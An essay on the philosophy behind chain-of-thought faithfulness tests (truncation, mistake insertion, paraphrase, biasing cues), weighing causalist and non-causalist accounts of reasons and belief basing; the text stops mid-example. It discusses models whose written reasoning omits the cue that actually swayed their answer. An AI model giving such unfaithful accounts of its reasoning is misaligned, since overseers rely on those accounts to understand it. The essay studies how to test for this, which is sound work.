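# Causalist assumptions in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness

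## What the tests measure and what counts as a reason

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically write that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, add up the three sides, and then answer 30 cm. Models often do better on hard questions when they write such text first. The text also looks like a record of how the model got to its answer, and many researchers use it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows the model's actual reasoning.

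That assumption is about faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning accurately represents the process that produced the answer. The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If a developer trains a separate component on human-written explanations and has it comment on a model's decisions, the comments will probably sound right, but nothing ensures that they describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation to be the model's reasoning.

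Nobody can therefore check faithfulness by reading an explanation and judging its quality. Anyone who could do that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. So researchers run experiments, and to design one they need some idea of what a "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that the field had no standard answer. Most researchers have since adopted a causal one, often without arguing for it. Barez and colleagues are unusually explicit in saying that an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another.

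### Four tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced versions of the first three tests below. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give an exact scoring rule for the fourth, though they go on to criticise it.

- Truncation. Researchers cut the chain of thought off partway, or delete it entirely, and have the model answer from whatever is left. If the answer stays the same, they infer that the reasoning was post-hoc (written after the answer was already settled) and count this as a sign of unfaithfulness.
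- Mistake insertion. Researchers put an error into one sentence, let the model continue writing from there, and then ask for the answer. An unchanged answer again counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, since the model seems to have ignored its own text.
- Paraphrase. A language model rewords the opening of the chain of thought without seeing the question, and the original model carries on from the reworded text. Here a change is the bad sign: if accuracy falls, the particular wording was doing work that a human reader couldn't see in the content.
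- Biasing feature. Researchers add a cue to the question that pushes the model towards a chosen answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer and its chain of thought doesn't mention the cue, the chain counts as unfaithful.

Lanham and colleagues wrote that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning which isn't post-hoc can still be unfaithful. They also acknowledged having no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare the text with. Researchers drop this caution when they turn such a test into a score for single chains. Zaman and Srivastava use a variant of truncation that replaces the whole chain with three dots. If $y$ is the answer with the original chain and $y'$ the answer with the dots, the chain scores 1 when $y' \neq y$ and 0, meaning unfaithful, when $y' = y$.

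Truncation and mistake insertion also measure different things, although both treat an unchanged answer as the bad result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its chain of thought from whether a wrong chain constrains what follows. A model could answer correctly without a chain of thought and still be led to a wrong answer by a false sentence in one.

### Reasons for doing something, and causes of doing it

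Philosophers studied what it is to act for a reason long before anyone tested language models. Most of that work concerns action, but its distinctions also apply to belief. The following example, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), illustrates them.

Ana hoovers her flat at seven in the morning. The floor needs doing today and she won't have time later. Those facts speak in favour of hoovering now, and they would do so even if Ana had never thought of them and had stayed in bed. They are a justifying reason: a consideration that speaks in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone acted or believed on it. Ana also knows that the noise will annoy her inconsiderate neighbour, and she counts that in favour of hoovering early too. Suppose, though, that she acts only because she'll be busy later. Then her lack of time is her operative reason,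 the consideration for which she actually acts, and the neighbour's annoyance isn't, even though she had it in mind and even though she might have acted on it. (The encyclopedia's own terms are "normative" reasons for the justifying kind and "motivating" reasons for the operative kind.)

Ana also grew up in a house where nobody left the cleaning until tomorrow. Her upbringing helps to explain why a dirty floor strikes her as something to deal with today. But she didn't weigh her upbringing when deciding to clean, and she wouldn't be hiding anything if she left it out when asked why she was hoovering. It is a background cause, a factor that affects which considerations someone treats as reasons without itself being one of them. The philosopher Constantine Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* that much of the psychology of self-explanation confuses background causes with reasons.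 He thinks people often correctly report the considerations they acted on but have little idea why they treated them as reasons. The mistake, he argues, is to take the explanation of why someone saw something as a reason to be the "real" reason, competing with the one the person gave.

Ana believed and approved of both considerations, the lack of time and the neighbour, but only the lack of time was her operative reason. Causalism is the view that an operative reason must be a cause of the action or belief it explains, so a causalist can say that the thought about her busy day, not the one about the neighbour, got Ana out of bed. Donald Davidson made this kind of case central to his defence of causalism in 1963. Non-causalism is the view that something can be an operative reason without being a cause, so a non-causalist must distinguish Ana's two considerations in some other way.

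Most philosophers now hold that an operative reason is a consideration, such as that Ana will be busy, rather than a mental state. It isn't obvious that a consideration can cause anything. When causalists call a reason a cause, they are most easily read as meaning that the person's taking the consideration into account caused the action. For a language model, the corresponding candidates are a sentence in the chain of thought and an internal state with the same content, and either can occur without the other.

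### An inference in three links

Someone who moves from "the answer didn't change" to "that wasn't the model's reason" relies on three claims:

1. The reason for an answer is a cause of it.
2. Removing a cause changes the effect.
3. The particular edit that the test makes would reveal that change.

Given all three, an unchanged answer shows that the sentence under test did not state the model's reason. The truncation and mistake-insertion tests use this inference directly. The paraphrase test also requires that a change that preserves the reason should preserve the answer.

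Only the first claim is causalism. The second is about causation in general, and the third is about experimental technique. A causalist can therefore still reject a test's conclusion, and I think it helps to see how before discussing whether causalism is true.

The second claim has a well-known problem. B counterfactually depends on A if B would have been different had A been different. David Lewis, who built the best-known theory of causation on this idea in 1973, held that such dependence between actual events is enough for causation but that causation doesn't require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't fire. Her taking aim caused the death, but if she hadn't, the second assassin would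 have killed him. If both had fired and each shot had been fatal, this would be a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has two or more causes that are each sufficient for it, so removing one doesn't prevent it. Lewis dealt with the first case by tracing the steps between cause and effect, such as the bullet in mid-air. A researcher who compares only final answers can't do this, because final answers don't show the intermediate steps.

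Language models sample their text at random from a range of likely continuations, so a probabilistic version of the claim suits them better. Lewis supplied one, in which an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause. This doesn't solve the problem of backups, because if a second route would have produced the answer just as reliably, removing the first would not lower the answer's chance.

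Some researchers who test models this way acknowledge the difficulty. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, then deleting one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so a model that reasons by several routes will appear not to use its written reasoning. The same paper describes a changed answer after deletion as a necessary condition for faithfulness. These claims conflict, because a model with several routes would be reasoning as it claims to and would still fail the condition. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified a related assumption behind older tests, in which researchers erase the most relevant words of an input and expect the decision to change. The assumption is that the parts of the input contribute independently, which is false when one part can substitute for another.

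The third claim can fail even when there is no backup reason. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten or transplanted sentences often had little effect on a model's decision, while sentences the model might plausibly have written itself had a large effect. It also found that models sometimes restate a deleted idea later. And because an edit changes only the text, a reason can still affect the decision after the sentence stating it is deleted, if an internal state carries the same consideration.

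*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that tries to avoid this problem by changing the model's parameters instead of its text, but the results are ambiguous in the same way. If the answer doesn't change, the edit may have missed the reasoning the model used, the model may have had several valid ways to reach the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful.

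### From cause to confession

In the biasing-feature test, researchers reverse the direction of inference by planting a cause and checking whether the model reports it. Zaman and Srivastava's rule covers only questions where the model switches to the cued answer. The cue has therefore made a difference, which is enough to make it a cause on Lewis's account. Backup causes are much less of a worry here than for truncation.

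The next step, from "this was a cause" to "a faithful chain of thought would mention it", is the weak point, because causalism doesn't support it. Causalism holds that every operative reason is a cause, but the test depends on something closer to the converse, that every cause strong enough to change the answer belongs in the explanation. Ana's upbringing may well be such a cause, and she gives her reason correctly without mentioning it.

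Barez and colleagues defend the step on other grounds. They require a faithful explanation to be complete, meaning it must disclose all the critical causal factors, because people need those factors to understand and predict what the model will do. It doesn't have to mirror every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain of thought compresses a computation spread across a large network into a short narrative, so a missing cue may show that the narrative is incomplete, not that it is false. Neither side has to say whether the cue was one of the model's reasons, since a causalist could reject the demand for completeness and a non-causalist who cares about predicting models could accept it.

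### Is 91 prime?

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime. It writes "91 = 7 × 13, so no" and answers "no", but it would have answered "no" without writing anything.

The factorisation is correct and settles the question, so the model has stated a good justifying reason, and a plausible one. It is unclear whether it was the operative reason. A researcher who applies the truncation test deletes the text, gets "no" again, and concludes that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. The argument assumes that if the factorisation had been the reason, it would have been a cause, that removing a cause would have changed the answer, and that deleting the sentence removed that cause. Because the answer didn't change, the researcher concludes that the factorisation wasn't the reason and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful.

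Different causal histories would produce this same result. Perhaps the model had memorised that 91 is composite and added the factorisation without relying on it, or perhaps it tends to answer "no" to any question of this form. It may also have found 7 × 13 internally before writing anything, in which case deleting the written line left the reason in place. Or the written line may have produced the answer on this occasion, with a memorised "no" available as an unused backup. Mistake insertion might distinguish some of these cases. If a researcher replaced the factorisation with "91 has no divisors except 1 and itself" and the model then answered "yes", the text would evidently constrain the answer even though the model could do without it. The example doesn't specify how the model would respond to this change. And if non-causalists are right, even knowing the full causal history might not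 settle whether the factorisation was the reason for which the model answered.

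## Philosophical arguments over whether reasons are causes

Majority opinion among philosophers on whether reasons are causes has changed twice. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) says that the received view since at least Descartes was the causal one, in which a person's willing something makes their body move. In the decades before 1963, followers of Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein turned most of their colleagues against this view. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013), in *Reasons, Actions, and the Will*, report that many philosophers of the time wouldn't accept that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" explains the kneeling by citing a cause. Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), then made the causal view dominant again. Non-causalists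 have been responding to the essay since it appeared.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson uses "rationalization" to mean an explanation that gives the agent's actual reason, although in everyday speech the word suggests a made-up excuse.

In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting the light on explains why the person flipped the switch but not why they alerted the prowler, so a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A primary reason, as he calls it, consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under the description in question, has that property. Ana, who hoovers at seven in the morning, has such an attitude and belief for each of her considerations. She wants the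 floor done today and believes that hoovering now will achieve it, and she wants to annoy her neighbour and believes that hoovering now will do that too.

Both pairs justify the hoovering in a thin sense, because each shows something Ana could say for it. But only one explains it, since Ana hoovers because of her busy day and not because of the neighbour. Explaining an action therefore takes more than showing what the agent could say for it. A person can have one reason to do something and still do it for another. Davidson argues that any account of acting for a reason has to make sense of the "because" in such explanations. On his own account it is causal, and the primary reason for an action is its cause.

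Davidson's rivals thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern. Davidson agrees that a reason does this. Learning that someone was repaying a debt, for example, gives us a new description of what they did and connects it with familiar practices. But he denies that this tells us how the explanation works. Cause and effect also form a pattern, so an explanation that places an action in a pattern can still be causal. He uses an example from A. I. Melden, a non-causalist of the time, in which a driver approaching a turn knows he should signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave at a friend. The setting shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

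Davidson concludes that, without a satisfactory alternative, only the causal account promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. This is an inference to the best explanation, and Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, summarises the main argument as the claim that there is no real alternative. Tanney (1995), in *Why Reasons May Not be Causes*, objects that Davidson gave no positive reason for invoking causation. She seems to be right about how the argument works, so it is only as good as Davidson's case against the alternatives. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes faces what philosophers now call "Davidson's challenge", which is to say what else makes one consideration, and not another, the reason for which someone acted.

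Davidson's conclusion is also limited. He argues that a reason must cause an action to be the reason for which the agent acts, but not that causing it is enough, since a reason can cause an action in the wrong way (a deviant causal chain). He also doesn't claim that taking away a reason always changes the action. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had objected that ordinary causal statements imply general laws, while "he did it because she threatened him" implies none. Davidson replies that someone who watches a rock break a window can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. On his view, "A caused B" is true only if some law covers the two events under some description, which for reasons and actions might be neurological. He adds that causal laws support claims about what would have happened otherwise. But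 a law can cover the rock and the window even if taking away the rock would have made no difference, because a second rock right behind it would have broken the window anyway.

Davidson thought people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the act. Causalists treat this as a mistake about a cause, which is a large part of causalism's appeal to anyone who suspects that a person or a model has given a good reason that wasn't the real one.

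### The logical-connection objection

According to Speaks, the most prominent argument against causal theories of action in the 1950s and early 1960s started from the premise that cause and effect must be logically distinct. A spark and a fire are distinct in this way, and we learn only from experience that one produces the other. But the want that explains an action seems to be tied to the action by its meaning, since wanting to turn on the light is wanting to do just what one then does. On this argument, the want therefore can't be a cause of the action.

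Davidson answers several versions of the argument that reasons cannot be causes. In one version, giving a reason merely redescribes the action, so there seems to be only one event and nothing else to be its cause. Davidson replies that people often redescribe events by their causes. Saying that an injured man was burned, for example, describes his injury by its cause, but the injury and its cause are still two things.

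His more general answer is that logical relations hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events. If A caused B, we can also describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by its wording alone, but that A caused B is still a fact about the world.

The objector might say that to want something is just to be someone who will do whatever they think will bring it about. The want and the belief together would then entail the action, much as being water-soluble and being placed in water entails dissolving. Davidson points out that mentioning solubility would still be informative, though less so than describing the crystal structure responsible for it. He also denies that wants are like solubility, because a single test defines solubility, while a want also shows itself in feelings and in actions that it doesn't explain.

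These replies seem to succeed, and they apply to the model asked whether 91 is prime. "91 = 7 × 13" entails that 91 isn't prime, which is a relation between two propositions. Writing the factorisation and writing "no" are two events in the model's output. The entailment neither rules out nor guarantees that the first event caused the second.

Part of the objection still stands. Severin Schroeder holds that reasons and causes belong to different categories. He says a thought can seem to be both only because "a thought" can mean either the event of someone thinking something or what they think. Even so, the event of thinking about a reason might cause the action.

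### Reasons as context

Wittgensteinians offer an alternative to the causal theory, although critics have long complained that non-causalists attack the theory without replacing it, as Fritts notes in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*. In *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations* (2009), Julia Tanney defends the view that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context in which it makes sense. She rejects the idea that words like "want" and "believe" explain by naming inner items that stand in law-governed causal relations to behaviour. She also thinks philosophers today misunderstand the Wittgensteinian position because they try to fit it into the usual dispute over whether mental states are real.

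Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, illustrates the approach with an example from Wittgenstein's lectures. Wittgenstein and his student James Taylor are walking beside a river when Taylor stretches out an arm and pushes Wittgenstein in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have unconsciously hated Wittgenstein. To decide, we would ask whether a church steeple was in view, whether Taylor had ever been unfriendly, what he says he was doing, and whether he usually tells the truth. What he says carries special weight, because the reason a person sincerely gives is normally their reason unless the rest of what they say and do counts against it. In giving it, they normally aren't reporting an inner process they have observed. None of this evidence is explicitly about causes. On this view, Ana's operative reason is whichever consideration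 makes the best sense of her conduct as a whole.

Whether this answers Davidson depends on what he was asking, and Queloz distinguishes two questions. One is how we tell which reason someone acted on. The Wittgensteinian answer describes fairly accurately how people settle this. Hutto (1999) argues in *A cause for concern* that Davidson's account doesn't explain it, because calling reasons causes doesn't tell us how we determine which reasons we act for. The objection is fair, since knowing that Ana's reason was whatever caused her to hoover doesn't help us find out whether she was thinking of her neighbour, unless we also know how to find the cause. For the same reason, researchers can't derive a test of a language model from causalism alone.

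Causalists usually say they care about the other question, which is what makes it true that someone acted on one reason and not another. Queloz discusses an example from the philosopher William Child, in which a birdwatcher tells a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and by how sustained it is, without any thought of causes. Yet the difference between the two songs is that different birds produced them. In the same way, facts about Taylor's character and surroundings might be evidence of a cause that nobody can observe directly. Queloz responds that Child has only shown that the difference between acting on one reason and acting on another could be causal, while Davidson's argument works only if it is causal. Queloz is right about the burden of proof, but the Wittgensteinian still has to explain what the difference is.

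Davidson holds that every mental event is also a physical event and that strict laws cover it only under a physical description. Critics say that on this theory, the fact that something is a reason makes no difference to what it causes. Hutto also argues that a version of Davidson's reply that keeps the theory stable can't explain how reasons are connected with actions. If he's right, Davidson failed to meet his own challenge. But a causalist could give up Davidson's theory of the mind and keep his account of "because".

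A non-causalist can also say that the pattern itself makes the difference. D'Oro defends this view in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, where her causalist raises a hard case against it. At the end of the Battle of Trafalgar, Nelson walked on deck in full uniform and was fatally shot. Historians have suggested that he wanted a glorious death, dreaded the scandal waiting at home, or was reckless. The causalist imagines instead that Nelson's memory failed him for a moment and he thought he was going for a stroll in the park. He told nobody, so nobody will ever have grounds to believe it, yet it still seems that this would be why he went on deck. The causalist complains that D'Oro treats real people like characters in novels, about whom there could be no such hidden fact.

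D'Oro accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which reason someone acted on. She argues that explaining an action means showing what made it the rational thing to do, so a report of a psychological process is the wrong kind of thing to decide between two such explanations, though she doesn't deny that Nelson had thoughts. She compares using such a report to settling a tied tennis set with a game of football.

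This is hard to accept in Nelson's case. If he thought he was going for a stroll, then the explanation that he sought glory is false, however well it fits everything else we know about him. D'Oro seems to have replaced the question of why Nelson went on deck with the question of which account of it makes most sense. People who ask whether an explanation is faithful are asking the first question. The example doesn't prove causalism, though, because what Nelson had in mind could determine which explanation is true without being a cause of what he did.

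### Settling a question

Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, develops a version of that idea. She agrees with Davidson that explaining an action requires saying why the person in fact acted, not just what justified the action from their point of view. But she objects that a belief and a desire can cause an action, and have contents that would justify it, without the agent having treated those contents as reasons. Davidson's explanation therefore leaves out the part that the agent's own reasons played. To include it, she starts from a different account of reasons, in which a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on one.

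Suppose Erin leaves a room because the meeting is over. The end of the meeting bears on her question, which is whether to leave. An observer asks a different question, why Erin left, and the answer is a fact about Erin: she took the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave, in doing so formed an intention to leave, and carried it out. The reason she acted on thus appears in the explanation as her answer to her own question. The explanation still works if the meeting wasn't really over, because she took it to be. Hieronymi extends the account to belief, where the question is whether something is so. This matters for language models because most of their answers are to questions about whether something is so.

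Hieronymi replies to Davidson that this explanation already distinguishes the reason someone acted on from the other reasons available. In Ana's case, the explanation is that she took her busy day, and not her neighbour's annoyance, to settle whether to hoover, which makes no reference to a cause. Hieronymi doesn't deny that there is a cause, and she leaves open whether the complicated fact about the agent is causally related to the action. She adds that the account excludes deviant causal chains, because an agent who settles a question, intends accordingly and carries out the intention can't be acting by accident.

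To explain what makes it true that Ana took one consideration and not the other to settle the question, Hieronymi says only that this is a matter of treating the consideration as conclusive, which is different from believing that it is conclusive. Davidson could ask his question again here, and a causalist might say that treating a consideration as conclusive just is letting it produce the decision. Hieronymi grants that she may have analysed what acting for a reason is without explaining any particular action. She compares her account to saying that Erin won a match by scoring more points than her opponent. That is correct, and any fuller explanation of the win has to fit it, but it leaves a lot out. Hieronymi therefore shows that one can describe acting for a reason without mentioning causes, but she doesn't show, or claim, that anyone could act for a reason without causes at work.

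### Two claims that causalists often combine

Schroeder's point that reasons belong to a different category from causes is compatible with most of Davidson's view, because "reasons are causes" and "explanations by reasons are causal explanations" are separate claims. Alvarez and *Two Orders of Things* (Queloz, 2017) both make this distinction, and some causalists accept only the claim about explanations.

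Alvarez rejects the claim about reasons. She argues that when we say someone's believing something explains what they did, "their believing it" refers to the fact that they believed it, which is no more a mental state than the fact that someone is diabetic. (Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, disputes arguments of this type, denying that explanations of the form "because p" show reasons to be non-psychological facts.) Alvarez then considers a weaker claim that a causalist could fall back on, that when someone acts for a reason, mental states or events suitably related to that reason cause the action. She thinks this gives up the bold claim that reasons themselves are causes, and she leaves open whether explanations by reasons are causal.

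Researchers who test models delete sentences or change internal states, which are the right sort of thing to be causes. If a non-causalist means only that a consideration such as "91 = 7 × 13" is a proposition, and that propositions don't cause anything, the researchers can agree and reword their conclusion without changing the tests. The objection is more serious if explaining by reasons has nothing to do with causes at all.

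Queloz argues that explanations by reasons are connected to causation. He describes what he calls the master argument for causalism, which holds that explanations by reasons explain why something happened, that only causal explanations can do that, and that explanations by reasons are therefore causal. He finds it implausible to deny the first premise, as some philosophers do, and looks for a way to accept the conclusion without treating reasons as causes.

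He does this by distinguishing two senses of "causal explanation". In the narrow sense, an explanation has to name or point to the event that was the cause, as when the ice melted because the temperature rose. In the wide sense, it need only mention some feature connected with the cause. The driver's being drunk explains a crash even if we don't know what immediately caused it. A glass's fragility explains why it broke, although the cause was the blow and fragility isn't an event. The same distinction would apply to Taylor's case. Taylor's noticing the steeple caused his arm to move. He believed that Wittgenstein would enjoy seeing it and wanted to please him, which explains why noticing it had that effect. What Taylor believed is his reason and isn't a cause, but the explanation is causal in the wide sense.

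This shows that someone can consistently accept one of the two claims and reject the other. It does less to answer Davidson's challenge, for which Queloz relies on the Wittgensteinian reply. Ana's belief about her neighbour is as much a feature of her as her belief about her day. Suppose noticing the time prompted her to act. Only one of her beliefs is relevant to why it did, and we need to know what "relevant" means. If it means causally relevant, Davidson was right about what distinguishes the two considerations, even if he was wrong to call them causes. If it means that one belief fits better with the rest of her life, we face the difficulty about Nelson again.

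| | Are reasons causes? | Are explanations by reasons causal? | What makes a consideration the operative reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | It caused the action |
| D'Oro | No | No | It makes most sense of the action, given what we know of the agent |
| Hieronymi | No, they are considerations that bear on questions | Leaves this open | The agent took it to settle whether to act |
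| Queloz | No | Yes, in the wide sense | It stands out in the pattern of the agent's reasons |

### Would the agent have acted otherwise?

Tests on language models check for counterfactual dependence, so it matters whether a non-causalist can accept that someone would have acted differently without the reason. D'Oro says a non-causalist can. Her example is Maria, who cycles to work and might be doing it to lose weight or to help the environment. We can find out which by asking whether she would still cycle if she were naturally thin. D'Oro also asks whether she herself would have gone to a conference on the nature of philosophy if it had been in Reading instead of Dublin, and she is sure that her nine-year-old wouldn't have come to the supermarket without the promise of a magazine. She thinks she can reach these conclusions without treating anyone's reasons as causes.

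A causalist will suspect that she has conceded the argument. Alvarez reports that some philosophers count explanations by reasons as causal simply because these explanations support counterfactuals backed by empirical generalisations. On David Lewis's account, counterfactual dependence between distinct actual events is enough for causation.

D'Oro could respond in two ways. She could say that some dependence isn't causal. Wittgenstein remarked that he couldn't intend to play chess if the game didn't exist, and the existence of chess isn't an event that causes anyone's hand to move. The claim about Maria might similarly describe what she would see a point in doing, without relating one event to another. This won't cover every case, since Maria's thinking about the environment and her getting on the bicycle do look like two events. D'Oro could also admit that the thought was a cause but deny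 that this made its content Maria's reason. D'Oro's position allows this, because she never denied that people have psychological processes, only that these settle which explanation is correct.

So a non-causalist can consistently accept the counterfactual and use it as evidence, alongside what the person says and how they behave at other times. But it can mislead. D'Oro thinks she may have gone to the conference both for its theme and for Dublin. If so, she might still have gone without one of these attractions, and it would be a mistake to infer that that attraction wasn't among her reasons. An action can also depend on something that wasn't a reason for it, since Ana might not have hoovered if she'd had a different upbringing. A causalist has to allow for both kinds of case too.

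The counterfactuals also differ in what they change. D'Oro imagines a different situation, such as a thin Maria or a conference in Reading, and asks what the person would do in it. A researcher who truncates a chain of thought leaves the situation unchanged. The number 91 is still 7 × 13 after the sentence saying so is gone, and a model that has taken this into account has no reason to change its answer. Asking the model about 97, which is prime, would be closer to D'Oro's question. If it still answers "no", its answer about 91 probably didn't depend on whether the number has divisors. If it answers "yes", its answers do vary with what its stated reason is about, although it might just have remembered a list of primes.

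## Thought experiments about believing something for a reason

Answering a question, such as whether 91 is prime, has more in common with forming a belief than with hoovering a flat or raising an arm. Philosophers of knowledge also dispute how reasons relate to causes, but for beliefs rather than actions. They call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it "basing", and test definitions of it against invented cases.

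Ye starts *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* with two students who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and who both expect an A. One expects it because of those results, and the other because he hopes for it. The first student's belief seems better, although her evidence is no better. In the terms of Korcz's *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (1997), her belief is justified, while his is merely justifiable. The hopeful student is like Ana, who knew that hoovering would annoy her neighbour but hoovered for a different reason.

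According to *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause* (Schönherr, 2022), almost everyone who writes on basing accepts that a reason justifies someone's belief only if that person bases the belief on it. The best-known argument against causal theories of basing starts from this principle.

### Sylvia and the spilled tea

Most philosophers think that basing is some kind of causal relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses Paul Moser's 1989 definition as its main example. On that definition, someone bases a belief in P on a reason Q when believing Q and associating Q with P causally sustain the belief in P "in a nondeviant manner". To associate Q with P, a person must at some point have been directly aware that Q supports P, though not necessarily in words, and must be disposed to think of Q when attending to the evidence for P. A reason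 sustains a belief if it keeps the belief in place, whether or not it first produced it. Some causalists require only that the reason once produced the belief. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, for example, but they still seem justified in believing it.

Korcz thinks the association condition is too strong. He imagines a bar that exposes its patrons to subliminal messages saying that it sells hot pretzels. A patron who responds reliably to such messages might know that the bar sells pretzels without ever being aware of the evidence.

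It is harder to say what "nondeviant" means. In a case from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. The belief rattles him, so he drops his cup of tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for thinking that his leg hurts. This is a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes a belief without being the reason for which the person holds it. The belief about his leg also depends counterfactually on the belief about Sylvia, because he wouldn't have formed it otherwise. A researcher who removed the belief about Sylvia would therefore see a change in the belief about his leg, but would be wrong to conclude that the first belief was his reason for the second.

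Moser excludes such cases by stipulation, while other causalists try to explain what is wrong with them. John Turri proposes that the reason must cause the belief in a way that manifests a cognitive trait, such as a habit of reasoning by a valid rule. Some steps between Sylvia and the scalded leg may manifest such traits, but the sequence as a whole doesn't. Ye proposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This excludes the Sylvia case, since nobody thinks that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg. So even causalists who disagree about the details agree that finding a cause of a belief isn't enough to find the reason for which someone holds it.

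### A definition that works like an experiment

*The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain 2011) gives the causal definition that most resembles an editing test. McCain relies on James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some circumstances. An intervention is an idealised experimental change. It alone sets the value of X, and it affects Y only through X. In the simplest version, each belief, desire or outside influence is a variable with value 1 if present and 0 if absent.

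The definition uses two technical terms.

- X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable fixed at some value.
- X is an actual cause of Y if, for at least one chain of direct causes leading from X to Y, changing the actual value of X would change the actual value of Y while interventions hold the direct causes of Y that lie off the chain at values within their "redundancy range". Values are within that range if setting the variables to them, with X left alone, would leave Y as it is.

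A person then bases her belief that p on a set of reasons R at a given time if and only if, at that time:

1. each reason in R is a direct cause of her believing p;
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of her believing p; and
3. if an intervention set all the other direct causes of her belief to 0 and left R as it is, she would still believe p.

Condition 1 rules out the man's belief about Sylvia as a basis for his belief that his leg hurts, because once the scald is held fixed, changing the first belief makes no difference to the second. But the condition has a drawback. Suppose Sally infers q from p, and then t from q. With q held fixed, changing her belief in p doesn't affect her belief in t, so by this definition she doesn't base t on p. McCain replies that her justification for t still depends on p, because p is among her reasons for q and q is among her reasons for t. That seems a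 reasonable use of words, but it means that the opening step of a long proof isn't strictly a basis for the conclusion.

Conditions 2 and 3 allow for redundant causes. Suppose that Sally has a good reason, *r*, for believing p. She also wants p to be true so much that wishful thinking, *w*, would make her believe it anyway. Either is enough by itself, so her belief is overdetermined. There are four possibilities:

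| Situation | *r* | *w* | Does Sally believe p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove only the reason | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Remove only the wishful thinking | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | No |

A simple edit removes only the reason, *r*, and Sally still believes p. On a simple counterfactual theory, *r* therefore isn't a cause of her belief, so it isn't her basis for it. McCain thinks this is wrong, and his definition avoids it. Removing only the wishful thinking leaves the belief in place, so *w* = 0 is within the redundancy range. If the experimenter keeps *w* at 0 and then removes *r*, the belief disappears, which makes *r* an actual cause. Condition 3 holds too, because *r* sustains the belief when *w* is gone. On McCain's definition, then, Sally bases her belief on *r*.

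To apply the definition, an experimenter would need to identify the other causes and be able to switch them off. Under the definition, Sally's reason is also a basis for her belief even though wishful thinking influences the belief too. McCain accepts this because dubious influences probably affect many ordinary beliefs. Flowerree's *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* questions whether McCain's account can capture the features that undermine a belief's justification, and raises a separate problem about direct causes.

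### The superstitious lawyer

Sally's reason would have been enough to convince her. In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a man whose reason wouldn't have been.

All the available evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight grisly murders, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth too. But the lawyer trusts tarot cards completely, and when a reading clears his client of that last killing, the reading alone convinces him. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a very complicated line of reasoning that proves his client didn't commit the eighth murder, and he recognises that it proves this.

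The lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome this desire. If he lost that faith, he would go back to thinking his client guilty, even with the proof in front of him.

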